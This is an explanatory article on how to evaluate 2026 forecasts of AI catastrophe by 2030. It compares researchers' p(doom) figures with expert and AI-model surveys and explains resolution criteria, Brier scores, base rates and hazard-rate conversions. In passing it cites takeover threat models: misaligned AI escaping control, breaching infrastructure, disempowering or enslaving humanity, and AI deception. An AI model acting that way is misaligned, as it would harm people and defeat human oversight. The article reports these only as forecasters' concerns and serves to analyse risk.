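# How to evaluate forecasts of AI danger by 2030: track records, intuitive probabilities and base rates for technology timelines

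## The warnings about 2030 and the terms needed to judge them

A forecast of AI danger is a claim about how likely artificial intelligence is to do great harm by some date. The harm is usually human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over events. The suspected cause is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task and that might pursue goals its makers never intended. Researchers call the effort to prevent such a mismatch "alignment". For years they have shared their personal estimates of the probability of an AI disaster, half-jokingly called "p(doom)", often without giving a date or defining the disaster. The general public learned of this practice in September 2026, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic as millions of people found out about it.

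A resignation prompted the warnings about 2030. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In the post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The sentence describes what other people believe and gives no probability, and "could" fits a chance of one in a thousand as well as one in two. Several colleagues confirmed that the belief is common, including Anna Wang of Anthropic and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI shared the worry but wrote that he did not know what his probability of literal extinction was. Forlini (2026),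 in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon gave no proof and no specific examples. The lack of a probability is just as serious a problem for anyone who wants to score the claim later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post within an hour and a half. He said Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." By "it" he meant AI killing all humans, and the decade runs to about September 2036. Two weeks later, The Irish Times published a column titled *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The headline seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, making a claim that neither man had made.

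On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published new estimates with earlier dates. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who has led the nonprofit Redwood Research, responded on X that day or the next. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as seeing "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI would stop his readers from living normally. They might be dead or enslaved, or caught in collateral damage such as released bioweapons or major wars. This is a much broader event than extinction, since it also covers people who survive such a war. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, credited the same statement to Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. But Wennerberg's essay is five days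 older and describes a New York Times reporter's reply to the same post by Shlegeris, so the attribution to Shlegeris is much safer.

The autumn's most quoted number came from Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On 26 November, Thanksgiving, he posted an open letter to his family on X titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he put the chance that humanity is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 at about that of a coin toss, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". This is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if a stated condition is met (here, that nobody deliberately slows the technology down substantially). He also gave a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable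 to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI system has taken over or because daily life has been badly disrupted. Jurkovic presented these as personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees more risk than many of his peers do. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits the condition.

Panels of experts who have answered questions about an AI catastrophe by 2030 give figures more than a hundred times lower than Jurkovic's.

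Some of the warnings seem to disagree only because they describe different events. Everyone dying is one way for humanity to be "destroyed or disempowered", so a person could consistently give 10% to the first and 50% to the second. Shlegeris's 20% for one year and Hubinger's 10% for ten years also refer to different events, so the higher figure doesn't show that Shlegeris is more alarmed. Other figures are defined even less precisely. Axios lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" next to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of extinction. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The event is clear, but he gives no deadline.

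### The basic tools

A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as "a 30% chance of rain in Dublin tomorrow". People could disagree about whether drizzle in one suburb counts as rain, so the forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules written beforehand for deciding whether the event happened. For the rain forecast, they might require the airport weather station to record at least one millimetre between midnight and midnight. None of the statements quoted above includes resolution criteria.

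Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events and about ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, someone who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

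The Brier score measures accuracy on each question and so picks up what calibration misses. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score on one question is (p − o)², a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event 50%, another gives it 1%, and it does not happen:

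- The 50% forecast scores (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25.
- The 1% forecast scores (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.

If the event had happened, the 50% forecast would still have scored 0.25, and the 1% forecast would have scored 0.9801, close to the worst possible score of 1. So if 2030 ends without a catastrophe, the people who said 1% will have much better scores on that question than the people who said 50%. This would be limited evidence in their favour, because the people who said 50% also thought there was an even chance of no catastrophe.

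The Brier score is most meaningful when averaged over many questions, but even then it barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which matters for rare disasters. Suppose ten of a hundred unrelated events happen. Someone who said 10% every time scores 0.09, and someone who said 50% every time scores 0.25, which is far worse. But someone who said 1% every time scores 0.0981, almost as good as the person who got the frequency exactly right. In general, the penalty for being wrong about a frequency is the square of the error, and the square of nine percentage points is only 0.0081. Over a modest number of questions, luck can easily make a bigger difference than that. The Brier score therefore clearly penalizes people who say 50% too often but does little to separate 1% from 10%, and a good part of the disagreement over AI danger lies between those two figures.

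A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. If 12 of 60 earlier rail tunnels opened on schedule, the base rate for opening on schedule is 20%. The cases counted, here the 60 tunnels, are the reference class, and choosing a different class can change the base rate. If only 1 of the 10 underwater tunnels opened on schedule, a planner who counts just those gets 10%. The choice is harder for AI and matters more. Someone who compares AI with earlier new technologies will find no case of human extinction, while someone who compares humans with species that met a more capable competitor will find many extinctions. Most of the disagreement between their forecasts comes from this choice of class.

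A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, for example a person who beats nearly all other entrants, year after year, on questions like "Will this government fall before 1 July?" The word comes from tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in the 2010s. Most of the questions were political or economic and resolved within about a year. It is unclear how far skill at such questions carries over to forecasting an unprecedented technology.

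### Capability forecasts and danger forecasts

Much of the confusion in November came from mixing up capability forecasts, which are about what AI systems will be able to do, and danger forecasts, which are about harm that AI causes.

The estimates that Shlegeris was answering were capability forecasts, so a forecaster could accept them without expecting AI to kill anyone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The group made this large revision because METR estimated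 that progress inside Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as it was before.

Christiano's best-known number is easy to misread for the same reason. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance, absent any slowing down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The forecast is about whether that power will exist, not whether a coup will happen. He assesses the harm separately. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and in September, Axios reported, he wrote that he expects permanent loss of control if developers build one without more robust alignment.

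The word "timelines", the field's usual term for such predictions, covers both AI capabilities and their consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things it can refer to, ranging from the date some AI system gains a particular capability, through the point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the course of events, to the date when everyone is physically dead. His own estimates differ by event. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and calls losing control of the future during that year realistic but unlikely.

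The chance of disaster by 2030 equals the chance that the dangerous capability arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of disaster by that date if it does, plus the chance that disaster happens without it. Suppose that last term is zero and two people both give superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. One thinks disaster by that date would then be 60% likely, the other 1%. Their forecasts of disaster are 30% and 0.5%, which differ by a factor of 60. If news made superintelligence by 2030 certain and nothing else changed, the forecasts would rise to 60% and 1%, and would still differ by a factor of 60. Evidence that AI is improving faster than expected should therefore raise both forecasts, but it cannot by itself settle how likely disaster is if superintelligence arrives.

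The capability that matters also depends on the disaster. Jurkovic named three routes to disaster: an AI system escaping control and breaching critical infrastructure, people using AI to help build biological weapons, and leaders handing too much decision-making power to machines. The last two don't obviously require superintelligence, so a danger forecast that covers all three routes needs to draw on more than one capability forecast.

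### The order of work

Judging one of these forecasts works best when the steps are taken in a fixed order, because most steps depend on an earlier one.

1. Write down the event, the deadline and any condition, in the forecaster's own words. Headlines are a bad place to find them, as the treatment of Hubinger and Jurkovic shows.
2. Find out how the forecaster arrived at the number. It may come from a model, from a count of past cases, or from overall judgement with no stated calculation, which is an intuitive probability (critics say that such numbers are simply invented).
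3. Check the forecaster's record, and note what kind of question it covers. Success with benchmark scores is evidence about the first factor in the multiplication above and says little about the second.
4. Set a base rate. The time to choose the reference class is before looking at the answer it gives, because anyone who starts from a conclusion can usually find a class to match.
5. Read the capability trends and ask how far they justify moving away from the base rate.
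6. Write down a probability of one's own, with resolution criteria precise enough that a stranger could score it in January 2031.

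## Pinning down the event, the deadline and the conditions

Since September 2025, three research projects have asked groups of forecasters about an AI catastrophe by 2030. Two got answers below 0.5%. The third asked about 24 dangers separately and got answers of 10% or more for most of them. The projects asked about different catastrophes, so these answers conflict much less than they seem to. The low figures are harder to reconcile with the autumn's warnings.

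### What the three projects asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey roughly once a month since June 2025. It recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the survey. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so experts' views can differ widely from a LEAP median.

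The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes. The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today means more than 800 million deaths. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance that it would by 2050.

Panelists also answered under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for 2030 as 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits its figures for 2050 (1% and 5%)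 and 2100 (2% and 10%), but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The same wave included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of that by 2050 at 62%, 31 times the figure for the larger catastrophe by the same date. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

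In September the Forecasting Research Institute put nearly the same catastrophe question to AI models. Its dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), shows forecasts from four leading models, which at the launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The models run every week, and each searches the web before submitting probabilities and a short rationale. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the forecasts of 10 September. The median, which with only four models is the midpoint between the middle two, was 0.47% for a catastrophe by the end of 2030 that kills at least 10% of humanity and has AI as its proximate cause. For 2050 the median was 6%, three times the figure from LEAP's experts, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

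The third project used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risk areas they knew, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. The main scenario was "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no further AI-specific safeguards. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development.

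The catastrophic level started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage of another kind. The full scale from MIT FutureTech includes "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold, and an event can cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

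The Delphi catastrophe is therefore closer to LEAP's smaller disaster, which also has a $100 billion threshold. LEAP's experts implicitly give that disaster about a 15% chance by 2031, so most of the apparent conflict between 0.3% and 10% comes from the projects' different thresholds. The Delphi panel still looks more worried, because its 10% applies to each of many areas separately, while LEAP's 15% covers all of AI and is for a disaster that needs only 50 deaths.

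Part of the remaining difference may arise because LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. If eight experts say 1% and two say 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.8%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, and such disagreement can make the mean much higher than the median.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer from "18 of 24" that it is high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely (1 − 0.9^18). But the risks overlap, and one disaster could count under several headings.

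The table sets these results beside the warnings.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None stated | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About September 2036 | None stated | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI stops people living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | About November 2027 | None stated | Maybe 20% |
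| Jurkovic | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | About 50% |
| Jurkovic | No holiday celebrations, because of an AI takeover or badly disrupted daily life | End of 2027 | None stated | 5–20% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None stated | About 50% |
| LEAP experts (median) | Over 10% of humanity dies, directly because of AI | 2030 | None | 0.3% |
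| LEAP experts (median) | The same | 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% |
| AIRO, four AI models (median) | At least 10% of humanity dies, with AI as proximate cause | End of 2030 | None | 0.47% |
| MIT Delphi experts (mean) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, in one risk area | September 2030 | No further AI-specific safeguards | At least 10% in 18 of 24 areas |

### How much of the gap the wording explains

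Jurkovic's 50% estimate is about 170 times LEAP's 0.3%. Part of the gap comes from his assumptions. Faisal reports that Jurkovic thinks AI could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027, which resembles LEAP's rapid scenario. Under that scenario, the experts' median is 1%, and the ratio falls to 50. LEAP's survey also closed five months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so 1% is the better starting point for a reader who now expects rapid progress.

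Differences in how the event is defined explain some of the remaining gap. "Disempowered" includes a future in which AI takes control and nearly everyone lives, which LEAP's catastrophe question excludes. AIRO's models get a separate question about disempowerment. But for the definition to explain the whole gap, LEAP's experts would have to consider a takeover without mass death almost fifty times as likely as the catastrophe they were forecasting. That would be surprising, so a large part of the disagreement between Jurkovic and the panel is probably real.

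The meaning of "cause" makes less difference, at least for forecasts to 2030. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a virus. People could argue over whether AI was the direct or proximate cause of the epidemic, and LEAP's panelists disagreed along these lines. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others saw substantial risks from non-AI routes. AIRO's median forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause is 1.1% by 2030, so even the broadest reading of "caused by AI" could do little more than double its 0.47% forecast for an AI-caused one.

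Even professionals can easily substitute one event for another. In its AIRO announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts LEAP's 0.3% with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei. Axios reported his estimate as the chance that things go "really, really badly," which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

### Moving a forecast to another deadline

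Two forecasts with different deadlines need a common one before anyone can compare them. The usual method uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of the event in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance of getting through t years without the event is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. A forecast of probability P within T years therefore implies

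h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T),

and the chance of the event within any other period of t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t.

If we take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% in ten years, the chance of no extinction in that time is 0.9. The tenth root of 0.9 is 0.9895, so the annual risk h is about 1.05%. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years after his September 2026 post, and 0.9895 to the power 4.3 is 0.956, which leaves about a 4.4% chance of extinction by then.

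Several writers reported Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years as a 10% risk by 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The summary line under the column in The Irish Times puts the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90%. At a constant rate, 10% by the end of 2030 means 2.4% a year and about 22% over the decade, so the earlier deadline more than doubles the claimed risk. Other outlets kept the original period, including Tom's Hardware, which included the ten years in the headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

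The mix-up probably began with Coxon's phrase "end of the decade", which sounds much like Hubinger's "next decade". Gowdy (2026) kept Coxon's phrase in the headline of *Ex-Anthropic And OpenAI Researcher Warns That AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. The phrase is unclear by a year, because some people end the decade with 2029 and others with 2030. "By 2030" is also unclear by a year, because it can mean the beginning or the end of 2030, and the difference matters for a high forecast. At a constant rate, Jurkovic's 50% by the end of 2030 is only about 41% by the beginning of that year.

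Jurkovic gave two forecasts, so the formula can be used to check whether they are consistent. He gave 50% for the period from his letter to the end of 2030, which is about 4.1 years, and that is equivalent to 15.6% a year. Dividing 50 by 4.1 gives only 12.2%, because simple division is accurate only for small probabilities. Over the 13 months to the end of 2027, the same yearly rate gives about 17%. This is consistent with his own forecast of 5 to 20% for that date, though near the top of the range.

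The 5 to 20% also covers severe disruption of daily life, which would take much less than destroying or disempowering humanity. His probability for the worse event by the end of 2027 should therefore be lower, which suggests that he expects the danger to grow. If it is 5%, the risk would have to rise to about 19% a year from 2028 through 2030 for the total to reach 50%.

### When a constant rate is the wrong assumption

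A constant rate suits dangers that stay much the same from year to year, such as large earthquakes in a region. AI is changing fast, and many of the feared outcomes need a capability that does not exist yet. Until that capability arrives, the yearly rate may be close to zero. The rate may then be high for a few years and fall if people learn to control the technology.

The annual risk implied by AIRO's figures rises and then falls. The models' median for the first 12 months is 0.01%. Their medians for later dates (0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100) imply about 0.14% a year from the end of those 12 months to the end of 2030, 0.29% a year over the following two decades, and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century. The medians of LEAP's experts, which reach 5% by 2100, imply a nearly flat risk of between 0.06% and 0.09% a year in all three periods. This flatness may partly result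 from taking medians, since the median expert for 2030 need not be the median expert for 2050.

A new capability can also raise the rate of a particular danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity forecast the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. By these estimates, still using 0.3% after AI models gain those abilities would understate the risk by a factor of five.

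The rate can fall just because years pass without a disaster. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI poses no danger and a 50% chance that it poses a 20% risk of disaster each year. Their forecast for the first year is 10%. After five years without a disaster, the second possibility is about half as likely as it was, so their forecast for the next year should be about 5%.

The 4.4% derived from Hubinger's forecast is a default for readers who know nothing more about his views. If he thinks there is no danger before 2029 and a constant danger afterwards, his 10% becomes 2.7% by the end of 2030. If he thinks nearly all the danger falls in the next four years, it stays close to 10%. Only Hubinger can say which he believes, so a writer who needs a figure for 2030 should ask him.

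### "Absent a slowdown"

Jurkovic's even-odds forecast is void if a substantial deliberate slowdown happens. Otherwise, it can be scored in 2031. Someone therefore has to decide whether there was a slowdown, and Jurkovic's wording gives little help. It is unclear whether a six-month pause at one company, a treaty that China ignores, or new safety tests that delay every release by a few weeks would count.

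By 2031 people will also have reasons to prefer one answer about whether AI development slowed. If nothing terrible has happened, those who gave high odds can call whatever rules exist by then a slowdown, while their critics can say that development never slowed "substantially". The forecast cannot be scored unless that disagreement is settled.

LEAP's ninth wave used a stricter condition. Experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because both models had already been released. People can check that ruling against criteria that existed beforehand,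 even if they find it pedantic.

The same American directive complicates the Delphi study, whose business-as-usual figures assume that governments and organisations add no further AI-specific safeguards. If the directive counts as one, that condition failed within a year of the survey, and nobody can judge those figures right or wrong. Saeri and colleagues also asked about "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that scenario the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and all 24 areas stayed at 5% or more. The researchers deliberately kept the description of this scenario short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, so it is just as unclear which real policies would count.

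A forecaster can avoid much of this by giving three numbers: the chance of a slowdown, the chance of disaster with one, and the chance of disaster without one. Suppose someone puts the chance of a well-defined slowdown at 40%, the chance of disaster after a slowdown at 10%, and the chance of disaster without one at 50%. Their overall chance of disaster is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%, which can be scored whatever governments do. Jurkovic's 50% cannot be compared directly with LEAP's 0.3%, because the 0.3% already reflects whatever chance of a slowdown the experts had in mind.

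The difference between two conditional forecasts is also a poor measure of what a policy would achieve. In the example, disaster is 40 points less likely with a slowdown, but governments might agree to slow down only after a frightening accident, and a world that has had such an accident may already be more dangerous. In that case, imposing a slowdown today could lower the risk by more than 40 points. It could also lower the risk by less, if the countries that agree on a slowdown would have handled AI well anyway.

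### Warnings that make themselves false

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 30% chance of failing this winter, so the owner lowers the water level and the dam holds. In spring the forecast looks like a false alarm, although it may have been accurate when the engineer made it and may have prevented a flood.

Most warnings about AI are meant to work this way. Jurkovic's letter calls for strict international rules to slow the race, and asks readers to raise the issue with their political representatives. If he succeeds, his condition won't be met and his coin-toss forecast won't apply. Hubinger's forecast has no such condition, so if his warning leads to effective safety measures and everyone is alive in 2036, his number will look too high. Events can have the same effect as warnings. Some of LEAP's panelists gave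 low odds to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first.

A forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that people heeded the warning and prevented it, and sometimes this is true. The explanation is more believable if the forecaster said beforehand which measures would lower the probability and by how much, and if somebody then took those measures. It is weaker if the forecast was unconditional, because someone who gives a probability of 10% all things considered should already have allowed for the chance that people would listen.

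### How the form of a question changes the answer

Even with a clear event and deadline, how a survey asks for a number can change what the number means. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

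In November 2025 critics objected that even the slow scenario required a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that panelists who expected less had no option to choose. A LEAP researcher replied that the phrase "best matching" covered anything slower, and agreed that the published results should include it. The researcher added that some participants had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

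The second, more serious objection was that a share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate has a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose the slow scenario answers "30%" whether barely confident or nearly certain of that share.

The institute's first description was almost right on one reading. If a panelist thinks there is a 51% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody will, they should expect an average share of 51%. That is also the chance that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid". But someone asked to predict the share might reasonably answer 100%, the most likely result, and the survey could not show which method each person used. The institute defended its approach at first and then changed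 the report, which by early December said that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* shows that a later wave avoided the problem by asking directly for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence has arrived before 2100.

This dispute does not affect the 0.3%, because the ninth wave asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe. But estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When the survey instead asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.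 The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The format and the examples changed together, so the result does not show which mattered more. A likely explanation is that people who think something is very improbable write down a small whole number, and the smallest one above zero on a percentage scale is 1.

LEAP's experts seem to have avoided the worst of this, since a median of 0.08% means that many of them gave small fractions of a percent. The institute has said that LEAP also tests how the format affects answers. The Delphi study may be more vulnerable. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among several categories tend to spread it too evenly, and an even split over the study's five levels of harm would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts' averages for the two likeliest catastrophes, dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, were 21.5%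 and 21.0%. Their closeness to 20% could be a coincidence, but Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

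## Finding out how the number was produced

Differences in wording and assumptions leave much of the gap between Jurkovic's 50% and LEAP's 1% unexplained. To judge the rest, a reader has to know how each forecaster arrived at the number. Danger forecasts mostly come from one of four sources, and some leave an outsider much more to check than others:

- An intuitive probability comes from overall judgement. Jurkovic's 50% and Hubinger's 10% are examples. An outsider can look at the person's record and stated reasons, and at whether the number fits the same person's other numbers, but there is no calculation to inspect.
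- A count of past cases gives a base rate. Shendruk makes a rough one by noting that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Anyone can go through the cases and argue that some don't belong or that others are missing.
- A chain of conditional steps splits the disaster into stages, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, and multiplies them. A reader who disagrees about one stage can change it and redo the multiplication.
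- A poll collects other people's numbers, as LEAP does. An outsider can check who answered, how the question read and how widely the answers spread.

Models that extrapolate trends mostly forecast capability, so they can feed into a danger forecast but don't produce one.

A poll can look more solid than it is, because each respondent arrived at an answer in their own way. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and that the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In their written reasons, participants speculated about what a powerful AI might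 do but gave no quantitative models of it. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, so Shendruk goes too far in concluding that combining such answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, and nobody knows which kind is more common here.

Some numbers have more than one origin. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines a chain with a poll. Its author assigned probabilities to 11 claims that would each give a reason not to expect disaster, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", and got a 42.22% chance of doom. The author then gave 60% of the weight to LEAP's median superforecaster, who put an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%, and got 17.42% (0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22%). The author calls the 60% largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight that the author gave superforecasters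 a year earlier, the result would be 9.1%.

The same author's published figure in 2025 was 3.38%, and about 12 of the 14 points added since then came from a change of method. The result of the chain rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%, and putting the old 37.5% through the new formula gives 15.5%. A reader who compared only the published figures could take the increase for a reaction to a year of alarming news.

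### The case against intuitive probabilities

Most of the autumn's figures were intuitive, and within a week of Hubinger's post critics were attacking the whole practice of giving such estimates. Their strongest point is that nobody calculated the numbers. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, writes that no one, including researchers at the leading companies, has a real formula for the odds of an AI apocalypse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he never knew how to put an exact number on it. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark that Harford (2026) quotes with approval in *The problem with P(doom)*. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, contrasts this with Covid, when epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier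 outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms.

Defenders of intuitive probabilities mostly accept all this, but reply that a probability can express a degree of belief without being based on a frequency. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance is saying that it seems as likely to them as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are red. The comparison makes sense even for an event that can happen only once, or one that would leave nobody alive to settle a bet. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that unique events can have probabilities, and contrast them with the view that every event is unique in some way. Among the critics of 2026, Gold grants that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that nothing is wrong with them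 in principle. The remaining dispute is about whether other people should give weight to one person's degree of belief.

Gold thinks the public gives Hubinger's 10% estimate too much weight. People assume it is an expert judgment because he is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, but no field has a record of predicting extinctions, and he left college only in 2019. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

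Leaving out the number can also mislead people. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Coxon's "could" leaves even more room for misunderstanding. Gold is right that listeners confuse a personal guess with a measurement, but a forecaster can deal with that by saying where the number came from.

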